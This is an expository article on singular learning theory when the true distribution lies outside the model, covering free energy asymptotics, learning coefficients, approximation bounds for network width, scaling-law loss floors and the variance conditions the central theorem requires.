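# Singular learning theory when the true distribution lies outside the model

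## Bayesian learning, singular models and the realisability assumption

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes how Bayesian learning behaves in models where many parameter values give the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe of the Tokyo Institute of Technology began developing it in the late 1990s, using tools from algebraic geometry. Neural networks are now its best-known application, but it also covers mixture models, hidden Markov models and matrix factorisations.

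Accounts of singular learning theory usually assume that some setting of the parameters exactly reproduces the process that generated the data. Such a process is called *realisable* by the model. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, call this condition critical to the standard results, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, assumes it in setting up the main theorem. A network trained on photographs or English text almost certainly does not meet it. How much of the theory still holds in that case depends on details that require some definitions first.

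### Models, losses and free energy

Suppose observations X_1, …, X_n come independently from an unknown true distribution q(x). A *model* is a family of distributions p(x|w), one for each parameter w in a set W of d-dimensional vectors. For a neural network, w is the list of all its weights. If the network predicts an output y from an input x, each observation is a pair (x, y), and in the usual model y equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise. If the noise has variance 1, the negative log density of y given x is half the squared error plus a constant.

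The *prior* φ(w) is a probability distribution over parameters, chosen before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability that each parameter gives to the data, and rescales the product so that it integrates to one. The result is the *posterior*:

posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) · p(X_1|w) ⋯ p(X_n|w).

The *expected loss* L(w) is the average of −log p(x|w) when x comes from q. It is low if w gives high probability to the things that actually happen. Putting q itself in place of p(x|w) gives the *entropy* S, which is the expected loss of a forecaster who knows the truth. The difference between the two is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* D(q‖p_w), the average under q of log q(x)/p(x|w). So

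L(w) = S + D(q‖p_w).

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. L0 denotes the lowest expected loss that the model can reach, w0 an optimal parameter, meaning one that reaches L0, and p0 the distribution that w0 gives. If q is realisable, then p0 = q and L0 = S. If q is *unrealisable* (more commonly, *misspecified*), L0 exceeds S by D(q‖p0), however much data there is.

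For example, suppose the model consists of the normal distributions with unknown mean w and variance 1, but the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4. The best choice is w = 0, which gives L0 = 2.92 (with natural logarithms, as everywhere below). The entropy is 2.11, so the gap is 0.81 per observation. More data cannot close it, because every distribution in the model has the wrong variance.

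The *excess loss* K(w) = L(w) − L0 measures how much worse w predicts on average than the best parameter. It is the average under q of the *log density ratio* f(x,w) = log p0(x)/p(x|w). In the realisable case K(w) is the divergence from the truth, and many papers define it that way. In the unrealisable case that divergence exceeds K(w) by the constant gap.

There are two natural ways to predict from a posterior. One is to draw a single parameter at random and predict with it; the expected loss, averaged over the draw, is the *Gibbs loss*. The other is to average the distributions p(x|w) over the posterior and predict with the mixture, whose expected loss is the *Bayes loss*. Suppose the posterior splits evenly between a parameter that gives the next observation probability 0.9 and one that gives it 0.1. A random draw then has an average loss of 1.20, while the mixture gives the observation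 probability 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69. The Bayes loss never exceeds the Gibbs loss because −log is convex.

The *free energy* F_n is minus the log of the probability that the model and its prior give to the whole sample:

F_n = −log ∫ p(X_1|w) ⋯ p(X_n|w) φ(w) dw.

Statisticians use the free energy F_n to compare models, preferring lower values. F_n is also tied to prediction, because each new observation increases it by exactly the loss of the posterior mixture on that observation. The expected Bayes loss after n observations therefore equals the expected value of F_{n+1} − F_n. Watanabe (2022) starts from this identity in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, and it explains why so much of the theory is about free energy.

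### Why neural networks are singular

Classical statistics assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and is shaped like a bowl around it. *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (Watanabe, 2010) defines the situation as *regular* if exactly one parameter w0 minimises L and the Hessian there (the matrix of second derivatives of L) is positive definite, so that the loss rises quadratically in every direction. Otherwise it is *singular*. Whether a model is regular under this definition therefore depends on the true distribution. Some papers, including *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (Wei and Lau, 2023), define regularity from the model alone. They require that distinct parameters give distinct distributions and that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the distribution responds to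 small changes in w, be positive definite everywhere. Neural networks are also singular under this second definition.

One hidden unit is enough to see why. Let the network's output be v·tanh(wx), where tanh is an S-shaped function that passes through zero. The parameter is the pair (v, w). Add Gaussian noise of variance 1, and suppose that the true target is zero, so that the outputs are pure noise. Then

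K(v, w) = ½ v² × (the average of tanh²(wx) over the inputs).

This is zero for every w when v = 0, because the unit's output is multiplied by zero, and for every v when w = 0, because the unit always outputs zero. The optimal parameters therefore form two lines that cross at the origin. The loss is constant along each line, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at every optimal point, and at the origin every second derivative is zero.

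Wei and Lau plotted the posterior of this two-parameter network at several sample sizes. When the target was zero, the posterior followed the cross. When the target was a non-zero member of the family, away from the crossing, the posterior was still far from Gaussian at 5,000 observations. A nearby singularity evidently matters at realistic sample sizes even if no optimal parameter lies on it.

Larger networks have many flat directions of this kind. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting the network's output. In networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. Murfet and colleagues point out that for ReLU networks the Hessian is degenerate at every parameter that reproduces the true distribution.

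### Counting parameters by volume

If the loss is flat in some directions, d is a poor measure of how many parameters the data have to pin down. The theory replaces it with a measurement of volume. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the parameters with K(w) ≤ ε, the nearly optimal ones. When K is an analytic function (one with a convergent power series around each point) and the prior is well behaved, V shrinks according to

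V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε goes to zero.

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient* and m, a whole number from 1 to d, is its *multiplicity*. Algebraic geometers call them the real log canonical threshold and its order. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly and nearly optimal parameters are plentiful.

Some cases need no geometry. Let each parameter range from −1 to 1 with a uniform prior.

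For K = w², the condition K ≤ ε means |w| ≤ ε^(1/2). So V = ε^(1/2), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1, the regular case in one dimension.

For K = w⁴, the same reasoning gives V = ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. K has only one optimal point, but its second derivative is zero there, so the case is singular. At ε = 0.0001, the nearly optimal region takes up 10 per cent of the prior, compared with 1 per cent for K = w².

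For K = (ab)² the optimal set is again a cross. Write δ for √ε; the condition is |ab| ≤ δ. If |a| ≤ δ, every value of b qualifies, which contributes a prior probability of δ. If |a| is larger, b has to satisfy |b| ≤ δ/|a|, and integrating δ/|a| from δ to 1 contributes δ log(1/δ). Altogether

V(ε) = ε^(1/2) · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

The exponent is 1/2 and the logarithm appears to the first power, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm comes from the crossing, where the strips along the two axes widen into each other. At ε = 0.0001 the region holds 5.6 per cent of the prior, while the corresponding region for the two-parameter bowl a² + b² holds about 0.008 per cent. The parameters must be restricted to a bounded region here, because the strips would have infinite area on the whole plane. The hidden unit with a zero target has the same λ and m, because on a bounded region its K lies between two constant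 multiples of (vw)².

Watanabe's 2022 review gives rules that cover many such cases. If K is a sum of terms in separate parameters, its learning coefficient is the sum of theirs; if K is a product of such terms, its coefficient is the smallest of theirs. A bowl in d dimensions is a sum of d squares, so its coefficient is d/2. For harder functions, the general method is *resolution of singularities*, a change of coordinates that turns K into a product of powers u_1^(2k_1) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), and the prior volume element into a positive factor times powers u_1^(h_1) ⋯ u_d^(h_d). The learning coefficient is then the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and all the patches that the new coordinates require. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, does this for K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, which comes from a small neural network, and finds λ = 3/4 with m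 = 1. This λ is half the value of d/2 = 3/2 for a regular model with three parameters.

### The free energy formula

The central result connects this volume to learning:

F_n = nL_n(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1).

Here L_n(w0) is the average loss of an optimal parameter on the sample, and O(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. The terms can be derived roughly by taking the factor exp(−nL_n(w0)) out of the integral that defines F_n, which leaves approximately the average of exp(−nK(w)) over the prior. Parameters with K(w) well above 1/n contribute almost nothing, and parameters with K(w) below 1/n contribute close to their full prior weight. The average is therefore of the order of V(1/n), which is n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) times a constant, and minus its logarithm gives the two middle terms of the formula. This sketch ignores the difference between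 losses on a finite sample and expected losses. Controlling that difference near the optimal set is the difficult part of the proof, and it requires, among other things, a bound on the average of f² in terms of the average of f.

In a regular model λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula reduces to n times the lowest loss on the sample, plus (d/2) log n. This is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives a coding interpretation. With n observations, each parameter of a regular model is worth writing down to a precision of about 1/√n, which takes ½ log n units of information per parameter. In a singular model, many of those digits do not affect the predictions.

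A smooth loss rises no faster than quadratically from a minimum inside W, so λ is at most d/2 whenever the prior is positive there, and it can be far smaller. For the hidden unit with a zero target and n = 10,000, BIC gives a complexity term of 9.2, while the singular formula gives 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4, up to the bounded remainder. Murfet and colleagues argue that, by BIC, almost no one should choose a deep network because d is enormous, but that BIC rests on a Gaussian approximation to the posterior that is invalid for networks.

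The same λ also determines how fast the expected Bayes loss approaches L0. This loss equals the increase in expected free energy when one more observation is added. Since λ log(n+1) exceeds λ log n by about λ/n, the expected Bayes loss exceeds L0 by roughly λ/n.

Realisability most visibly affects the formula's leading term, nL_n(w0). If the true distribution is realisable, this term is the true distribution's own loss on the sample, and no model does better on average. Otherwise, the term includes an extra loss that averages L0 − S per observation, so the total excess grows in proportion to n, while the complexity terms grow only like log n.

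### Why a network of fixed size misses the truth

The universal approximation theorem does not guarantee that the target belongs to the class of functions a given architecture can represent. Under the theorem, neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, but the network may have to grow. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) stresses, when it turns to networks of fixed size, that this accuracy comes from using networks of increasing complexity. If the target lies outside the class, the theorem guarantees only that some larger network will come closer to it.

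For example, no network with one hidden layer of finitely many tanh units can realise the function x² on the interval from −1 to 1, although adding units can make the gap L0 − S as small as one likes. A finite sum of tanh curves is analytic, so if it agreed with x² on an interval, it would agree with it on the whole real line. This is impossible because the sum is bounded there and x² is not.

Counting dimensions suggests that the true distribution normally lies outside the model. A network with d weights defines a family of at most d dimensions inside an infinite-dimensional space of distributions, so the true distribution would belong to that family only by coincidence. The noise must also match. A network that computes the right curve is still misspecified if the real scatter around the curve is not Gaussian or has a different variance from the one the model assumes.

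Petersen and colleagues show that, for all activation functions in practical use, the set of functions a fixed architecture can compute is not closed in the usual L^p distances, so networks of one size can converge to a function that no network of that size computes. For example, as h shrinks, the output of the two-unit network (tanh(x + h) − tanh(x))/h converges to the derivative of tanh, which no network with a single layer of tanh units computes at any finite width, and its outgoing weights, ±1/h, grow without limit. In such a case the model can approach the lowest loss but never attain it, so w0 does not exist. Bounding the weights makes the set of functions closed and removes this problem. Watanabe's theorems take W to be closed and bounded, which guarantees an optimal parameter. However, every function outside the set then lies at a positive distance from it, so L0 is strictly greater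 than S for any such function.

Experimenters can ensure realisability by generating data from the model itself. In one test, Murfet and colleagues drew the weights of a network at random, generated data from it, and trained a network of the same architecture on those data. With real data, realisability is not guaranteed. Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, draws on the statisticians' maxim that all models are wrong and treats any model and prior as a fictional candidate to be checked against an unknown source.

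### Four cases

Whether the true distribution is realisable is separate from whether the model is regular, so there are four combinations. Two small models can produce all four, a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean, and a hidden unit v·tanh(wx) with Gaussian noise of variance 1 and inputs distributed uniformly between −1 and 1.

| | Realisable: L0 = S | Unrealisable: L0 > S |
|---|---|---|
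| **Regular** | Normal model, data with variance 1. λ = 1/2, m = 1 | Normal model, data with variance 4. λ = 1/2, m = 1, gap 0.81 |
| **Singular** | Hidden unit, target zero. λ = 1/2, m = 2 | Hidden unit, target x². λ = 1/2, m = 2, gap 0.1 |

In the last entry, the target x² is symmetric about zero and v·tanh(wx) is antisymmetric, so their product averages to zero over the inputs. The expected squared error is therefore the sum of a part due to x² alone, which no choice of weights can reduce, and a part due to v·tanh(wx) alone. The unit does best by outputting zero. Its excess loss is the same function of v and w as for a target of zero, so λ, m and the crossing lines of optimal parameters are also the same. The misfit doesn't affect the geometry near the optimum and only adds a constant loss of 0.1 per observation. At 10,000 observations, this adds 1,000 to the free energy, compared with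 complexity terms of about 2.4.

Watanabe's 2010 paper lists three of the four combinations as settled: realisable and regular, realisable and singular, and unrealisable and regular. Earlier work had proved a universal relation between training error and error on new data in each. The paper mainly studies the fourth combination, unrealisable and singular, which includes trained networks. Models in this class do not all behave the same way. The hidden unit with the target x² obeys the free energy formula above, with L0 in place of S. But Watanabe's 2012 paper notes that the bound on f² that the proof needs, which holds automatically in the other three cases, does not hold in general in this one.

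## Why a network that cannot match the truth can still predict well

The gap L0 − S can be very small. It is 0.81 for the normal model with the wrong variance, but it might be a thousandth of that for a wide network fitted to a smooth curve. How well a network predicts depends on the size of this gap, and on what the network loses by having only n observations to learn from. The expected Bayes loss splits accordingly:

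expected Bayes loss = S + (L0 − S) + (expected Bayes loss − L0).

The entropy depends only on the data source, while the gap also depends on the choice of model. The last term, the *finite-data excess*, is about λ/n wherever the free energy formula holds. For the single hidden unit with target x², the entropy of the noise is 1.42, the gap is 0.1 and the finite-data excess is about 0.5/n. After 1,000 observations this excess is about 0.0005, so nearly all the improvement a better forecaster could still make would come from reducing the gap.

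As a fixed network learns, only the finite-data excess shrinks, and it does so with or without realisability. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density at w divided by the density at w0 equals the ratio of their priors times exp(−n[L_n(w) − L_n(w0)]), where L_n is the average loss on the sample. For large n the bracket approaches K(w), so every parameter with positive excess loss becomes exponentially unlikely relative to w0. The entropy cancels from this ratio, as would any constant added to the loss of every parameter. The posterior therefore concentrates near the best available parameters, even if they are imperfect. Shrinking the gap between these parameters and the truth requires changing the model, for instance by widening the network.

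### How fast the gap shrinks with width

The universal approximation theorem guarantees a small gap at some width but does not give the width. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved a rate for networks with one hidden layer. The rate depends on how strongly the target function f oscillates. Write f as a superposition of waves, let f̂(ω) be the amplitude at frequency ω, and define

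C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω.

Suppose that C_f is finite and that all inputs lie within a distance r of the origin. Then for every width H some network f_H with H sigmoid units (S-shaped functions that level off on both sides) satisfies

average of (f − f_H)² ≤ (2rC_f)² / H,

whatever the distribution of the inputs. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, the gap is half the squared error, so it is at most 2(rC_f)²/H.

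The idea of the proof is to write f, apart from a constant, as an average of infinitely many single units, each with an outgoing weight of at most 2rC_f. If we draw H of these units at random from the right distribution and take their mean, the expected squared error falls as 1/H, as it does in an opinion poll with H respondents. At least one possible draw has a squared error no larger than the expected value, so a network that meets the bound must exist.

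Networks have an advantage here because they can adjust their units to the target. Suppose we instead choose H functions in advance, such as polynomials or sine waves, and fit only their coefficients. With k inputs, the squared error for the worst target in the same class then falls no faster than (1/H)^(2/k). For ten inputs, cutting that error tenfold takes 100,000 times as many fixed functions, whereas ten times as many hidden units cut the network's error bound tenfold. Fixed functions do worse because exponentially many mutually orthogonal waves share the same frequency, and any short list omits most of them.

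C_f can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which makes the theorem's 1/H rate of little use. The theorem also establishes only that good weights exist, and training might not find them. *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* (Barron, 1994) shows that for the standard sigmoid, incoming weights of order √H log H are enough to keep the rate, so the parameter set can stay closed and bounded at each width, as Watanabe's theorems require.

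### The best width for a given amount of data

A wider network has a smaller gap but more parameters to learn. With k inputs and H hidden units it has (k + 2)H + 1 of them. Taking λ at its ceiling of half the number of parameters, and assuming that the finite-data excess is λ/n at every width, the loss above entropy is at most about

2(rC_f)²/H + (k + 2)H/(2n).

Setting the derivative with respect to H to zero makes the two terms equal. The best width is H = 2rC_f √(n/(k + 2)), and the sum is then 2rC_f √((k + 2)/n).

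With ten inputs, r = 1, C_f = 5 and n = 120,000, the formula gives a width of 1,000 units. The gap is then at most 0.05 and the finite-data excess is 0.05, so the total is at most 0.1 above the entropy. With 100 units, the excess would fall to 0.005, but the bound on the gap would rise to 0.5. With 10,000 units, the bound would be 0.005 and the excess 0.5. However, a network of that size has as many parameters as observations, so one should not expect λ/n to be accurate.

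With 12 million observations, the best width is 10,000 and the total is 0.01. The loss approaches the entropy as data and width grow together, even if no network in this sequence matches the target. The approach is slower than in a realisable model of fixed size. Here a hundred times as much data reduces the loss above entropy tenfold, while a λ/n law with no gap would reduce it a hundredfold.

Barron's 1994 paper proves a bound of this type for an exactly defined estimator, least squares with a complexity penalty, when outcomes lie in a known bounded range. The proof does not require the target to belong to any finite-dimensional family. The bound on the squared error is of order C_f²/H + (kH/n) log n, and the best width is of order C_f √(n/(k log n)). The extra logarithm favours a somewhat narrower network than the calculation above. Since C_f is unknown in practice, Barron also chooses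 the width from the data, by minimising the training error plus a penalty for the length of a code that describes the parameters. This gives a bound of the same order. The code length can also be read as minus the log of a prior probability.

In a singular model, λ can be far below its upper bound of half the number of parameters. If λ were a quarter of that bound at every width, the best width would double and the loss above entropy would halve. Flat directions in the loss thus make it worthwhile to use a bigger network, which has a smaller gap.

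### Fit against complexity inside one model

A similar trade takes place within a single network, without anyone adjusting its width. Suppose that the loss has two separate low-lying regions. The best parameter in the simple region has an expected loss that is higher by ΔL, but its local learning coefficient, the volume exponent computed only near that parameter, is lower by Δλ. Restricting the integral in the definition of the free energy to a region U gives the region's own free energy F_n(U), and the posterior probability of U is proportional to exp(−F_n(U)). Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, use the expansion

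F_n(U) = nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n + O(log log n),

where w* is the best parameter in U. Subtracting one region's free energy from the other's, and replacing sample losses by expected ones, shows that the simple region has the larger share of the posterior as long as

nΔL < Δλ log n.

The left side grows in proportion to n and the right side only in proportion to log n, so the posterior eventually favors the complex region. With ΔL = 0.01 and Δλ = 5, the two sides are equal when n/log n = 500, or n ≈ 4,200.

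| Observations | Cost in fit, nΔL | Saving in complexity, Δλ log n | Approximate posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | 45 billion to 1 for the simple region |
| 4,000 | 40 | 41.5 | 4 to 1 for the simple region |
| 5,000 | 50 | 42.6 | 1,700 to 1 for the complex region |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | 10²³ to 1 for the complex region |

The change is abrupt enough that Cullen and colleagues call it a first-order phase transition. For any one sample, the number of observations at which it happens is less certain than the table suggests. If the complex region contains the truth and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, the difference between the two regions' total losses on 4,200 observations has a standard deviation of about 9. Near the switch, each new observation shifts the balance between the regions by just under 0.009, so chance alone can make the switch happen about a thousand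 observations earlier or later. The terms left out of the expansion also shift it.

The switch to the complex region also comes later than is best for prediction. Inside one region the expected loss on the next observation is about L(w*) + λ/n, so the complex region predicts better once Δλ/n falls below ΔL, which happens at n = 500 in this example. But the free energy adds up the losses on all observations so far, including the early ones on which the complex region did worse, so that region has the higher free energy until n is near 4,200. As Watanabe notes, the model and prior with the lowest free energy are generally not the ones with the lowest expected Bayes loss. Here the delay raises the expected loss by less than 0.01 per observation.

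Cullen and colleagues calculate λ for networks whose hidden units square their input, trained to add numbers modulo a prime p. For a generic solution with K distinct units, and K not too large, λ = K(3p − 1)/2. Each unit has 3p weights, but one direction per unit does not count toward λ because the incoming and outgoing weights can be rescaled without changing the output. With p = 97, each further distinct unit adds 145 to λ. At n = 5,000, that unit would have to lower the loss by about 0.25 per observation for the posterior to favor it. This comparison applies to the posterior as n grows. Cullen and colleagues treat separately the question of when gradient descent moves between regions on a fixed data set, because training need not follow the posterior.

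This competition involves misspecification even if the whole model is realisable. Suppose the complex region contains a parameter that reproduces the truth exactly, while the best parameter in the simple region has a loss that is higher by ΔL. The simple region is then an unrealisable model in its own right, and the log density ratio in its free energy compares each parameter with the region's own best distribution instead of with the truth. The expansion for F_n(U) therefore requires the unrealisable version of the theorem. If the optimum of the simple region is also singular, the bound on f² can fail there, and the expansion may fail with it. Suboptimal regions remain unrealisable even when an experimenter makes the whole model realisable by generating data from a network of the same architecture.

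### Scaling laws and the loss floor

For text, nobody knows S or anything like C_f, so researchers infer the gap from the losses of models of many sizes. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, modelled the loss of a language model with P parameters, trained on T tokens (words or pieces of words), as

loss = E + A/P^α + B/T^β.

The formula is based on a classical decomposition of risk much like the one above. E should correspond to the entropy of text, A/P^α to the shortfall of a model of limited size, and B/T^β to the effect of limited training. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) gives the still usual interpretation that a language model's loss should approach the entropy of text as P and T go to infinity. This assumes that the gap L0 − S goes to zero as the model grows.

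*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) refitted the formula to the 2022 data and obtained E = 1.82 nats per token, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, these constants give a loss of 1.97, which is the floor of 1.82 plus 0.08 for limited size and 0.07 for limited data. Only about 8 per cent of the loss is therefore above the floor, even though the model could be very far from realising the distribution of English.

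Both power laws decay more slowly than the theoretical ones. Ten times as many parameters reduce the size term by a factor of 2.2, compared with ten in Barron's bound. The data term also falls much more slowly than λ/n. Barkeshli and colleagues found slow decay even on an artificial language in which each token depends only on the one before. Counting pairs of tokens would give an excess proportional to 1/T, but their two-layer transformers had an average exponent of 0.55. Reading B/T^β as the finite-data excess of a Bayesian learner would therefore be a mistake. On the 2022 data, fitting a separate curve for each model size gave about a sixth of the joint formula's mean squared error, though with many more adjustable constants.

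The fitted floor depends heavily on the formula. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, compared the 2022 formula with one that raises the sum of the size and data terms to a fitted power before adding E. They fitted both to the same runs:

| Training runs | Floor, 2022 formula | Floor, *Skaling* formula |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer, an existing grid of runs | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| The team's own grid | 1.75 | 1.14 |

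The new formula predicts held-out runs better than the older one. On the Farseer data, its average error for models larger than those in the fit is 0.47 per cent, against 1.48 per cent. But Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the entropy of the text is almost zero. The fitted power makes the decaying term flatten more slowly, so this term can fit curvature that the older formula has to fit with a higher floor. None of their runs is large enough for the loss to stop falling, and the data determine the total loss but not how it divides into a decaying term and a constant. The standard deviations of the fitted floors, at most 0.06 for the values in the table, measure how much each floor changes when some runs are left out, not how much it depends on the choice of formula.

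Even when the formula is settled, the values of its constants may not be. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, constructed a synthetic example in which two sets of constants fit within 1 per cent of the optimum. At 300 times the largest training compute, their predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differ by a factor of 75. On four real collections of runs, sets of constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure gave predictions that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread arises because the standard procedure optimises imperfectly, but the synthetic example shows that better optimisation would not always remove it.

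*Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the 2022 formula to particle-physics models that sort jets, sprays of particles from collisions, into 210 classes. Some jets are inherently ambiguous, so the lowest possible loss, or floor, must be above zero. The fit nevertheless put the floor near zero and gave only an upper limit of about 0.2.

More and larger runs would reduce these uncertainties, but they could not separate entropy from permanent misfit. Suppose a model's gap approaches a limit G instead of zero as the model grows according to some recipe. The losses then level off at S + G. If S were higher by 0.1 and G lower by 0.1, every measured loss would be the same, so we cannot distinguish the two cases from losses alone. A gap that shrinks very slowly causes a similar problem. A term proportional to P^(−0.02) falls by only 9 per cent between 100 million and 10 billion parameters, so a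 fit would include most of it in E.

A limited context is one source of permanent misfit. A transformer that sees only the previous 50 tokens cannot use any earlier ones, whatever its width. For two-layer transformers trained on the same corpus of web text, Barkeshli and colleagues estimated a floor of 3.18 with a context of 50 tokens and 2.80 with a context of 100. The two estimates also differed in batch size, parameterisation and fitting method, so context may not account for the whole difference. Both floors depend on the kind of network as well as the kind of text. Barkeshli and colleagues add that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because there is no true generative model from which to compute it. For text sampled from a known table of probabilities, one can compute S independently and estimate the misfit as the floor minus S.

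Measured losses on natural text give an upper limit on S, since no model can have an expected loss below the entropy on text it has not already seen. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte for models given 512 bytes of context. The best model measured with that much context, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, which limits the entropy directly without relying on the extrapolation. The paper varies its assumed floor between these two values to test how much its results depend on it.

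## What the central theorem needs when the truth lies outside the model

The free energy formula does not require realisability. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, state it under three kinds of conditions. The log density ratio f(x,w) must be analytic in w with well-behaved averages, the parameter set must be closed and bounded with a suitable prior, and the average of f² must be at most a constant times the excess loss K. The bound on f² holds automatically when the true distribution is realisable, so accounts that assume realisability don't need to mention it.

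### Signal and noise near the optimum

The rough derivation of the formula averaged exp(−nK(w)) over the prior, but the free energy contains the integral of exp(−nK_n(w)) φ(w), where K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w0) is the excess loss on the sample. nK_n(w) is random because it is the sum of f(X_i,w) over the n observations. Its mean is nK(w), and its standard deviation is √n times that of f(X,w).

This noise hardly matters far from the optimum. Watanabe showed in his 2012 paper that, for any fixed r below 1/2, parameters with K(w) ≥ n^(−r) contribute a negligible amount to integrals of this kind. For these parameters, nK(w) is at least n^(1−r), while the largest fluctuation anywhere in W is only of order √n.

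The parameters that determine λ are much closer to the optimum, where K(w) is about 1/n, so nK(w) is about 1. If the variance of f is at most a constant times K, the noise there is also of order 1 and changes the integral only by a bounded random factor. If the variance is much larger than K, the noise can be much larger than the mean. Suppose K(w) = w⁴ and the variance of f is w². With 10,000 observations, nK(w) reaches 1 at w = 0.1, where the standard deviation of nK_n(w) is 10. Sampling noise would then largely determine which parameters fit best, and V(1/n) would be a poor guide to the free energy.

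### The standard form

To control the noise, we can separate its size from its random part by writing

nK_n(w) = nK(w) − √(nK(w)) · ξ_n(w),

where ξ_n(w) is the sum of K(w) − f(X_i,w) over the observations, divided by √(nK(w)). Away from the optimal set, ξ_n(w) is approximately Gaussian for large n. On the optimal set it is 0/0, and near a singularity its limit can depend on the direction of approach. Watanabe's 2022 review presents this as one of two basic mathematical problems in singular statistics, along with measuring the volume V(ε).

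Resolution of singularities helps with both. Write w = g(u) for its change of coordinates, and u^(2k) for the product of powers that K becomes. Suppose that f is *divisible* by u^k, meaning that

f(x, g(u)) = u^k · a(x,u)

for some function a that is analytic in u. Since the average of f under q is u^(2k), the average of a must be u^k. Substituting into K_n gives the *standard form*:

nK_n(g(u)) = n u^(2k) − √n u^k ξ_n(u), with ξ_n(u) = (1/√n) Σ [u^k − a(X_i,u)].

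Division by zero no longer occurs. As n grows, ξ_n converges to a Gaussian process ξ, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. The convergence is uniform in u, so it holds on the optimal set, including at its singularities.

For the hidden unit v·tanh(wx) with target x², we can check divisibility by hand. The best output is zero, so

f = −y·v·tanh(wx) + ½v² tanh²(wx).

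The function T = tanh(wx)/w is analytic even at w = 0, where it equals x. In terms of T, f = vw·(−yT + ½vwT²), and K is (vw)² times half the average of T². That average is positive, so rescaling v turns K into u_1²u_2², and f is divisible by u_1u_2, with quotient a. At the crossing point u_1 = u_2 = 0, a equals −√6·xy and has variance 2.86. If the target is zero, the variance is exactly 2.

The average of a² is 2 at every optimal point whenever the distribution is realisable, and Watanabe's 2012 paper uses this fact. In this example, the misfit makes the noise larger.

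### How λ and m come out of the integral

If we write t for n u^(2k), the standard form becomes t − √t·ξ_n(u), in which n no longer appears explicitly. For large n, the prior density of t is proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) t^(λ−1). The integral is therefore approximately

n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) ∫∫ t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t ξ_n(u)) dt du*,

where du* is a measure concentrated on the part of the optimal set that determines λ and m. Minus the logarithm of this expression is λ log n − (m−1) log log n, plus a term that depends on the data through ξ_n and stays bounded in probability.

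In one dimension with K = u², a flat prior and a ξ_n that doesn't vary with u, we can do the integral exactly:

∫ exp(−nu² + √n u ξ_n) du = √(π/n) · exp(ξ_n²/4).

Its negative logarithm is ½ log n − ½ log π − ξ_n²/4. If ξ_n is 2, the noise lowers the free energy by 1, regardless of the number of observations.

### Where realisability enters

Divisibility follows if the average of f² under q is at most a constant times K. In the new coordinates, the average of f² is then at most a constant times u^(2k). If f contained too low a power of some u_j, the average of f² would exceed this bound as u_j approached zero.

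When q = p0, the bound comes from the fact that probabilities add up to one. By definition p(x|w) = p0(x)·e^(−f), so the average of e^(−f) under p0 is 1, and

D(p0‖p_w) = average under p0 of (f + e^(−f) − 1).

The expression in parentheses is never negative, and for small f it is close to f²/2. At f = 0.1, the expression is 0.0048 and f²/2 is 0.005. Near the optimum, the divergence is therefore about half the average of f². For large positive f the expression grows only like f, so the proof also needs conditions on the tails of f. In the realisable case K is this divergence, and the bound holds.

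If q differs from p0, K is still the average of f under q, but the average of e^(−f) under q need not be 1. Positive and negative values of f can then nearly cancel. For example, if f is 0.1 on half of the observations and −0.0999 on the other half, K is 0.00005 and the average of f² is about 200 times as large. In a realisable model, the average of f² would be about twice K for such small values of f.

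### Two versions of the condition

In 2010 Watanabe called a true distribution and a model *renormalisable* if there are positive constants A and ε such that

K(w) ≥ A · D(p0‖p_w) whenever D(p0‖p_w) ≤ ε.

Together with the estimate of the divergence, this bounds the average of f² under p0 by a constant times K. Watanabe's later work instead assumes *relatively finite variance*, which means that for some constant c and every w in W,

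average under q of f(x,w)² ≤ c · K(w).

The left side equals the variance of f plus K². On a bounded parameter set, K² is at most a constant times K, so the condition can be stated with either the variance or the mean square. Learning theorists use a closely related inequality, the Bernstein condition. Papers on neural networks have used both of Watanabe's versions. Wei and Lau add renormalisability when they drop realisability, while Murfet and colleagues refer the reader to relatively finite variance.

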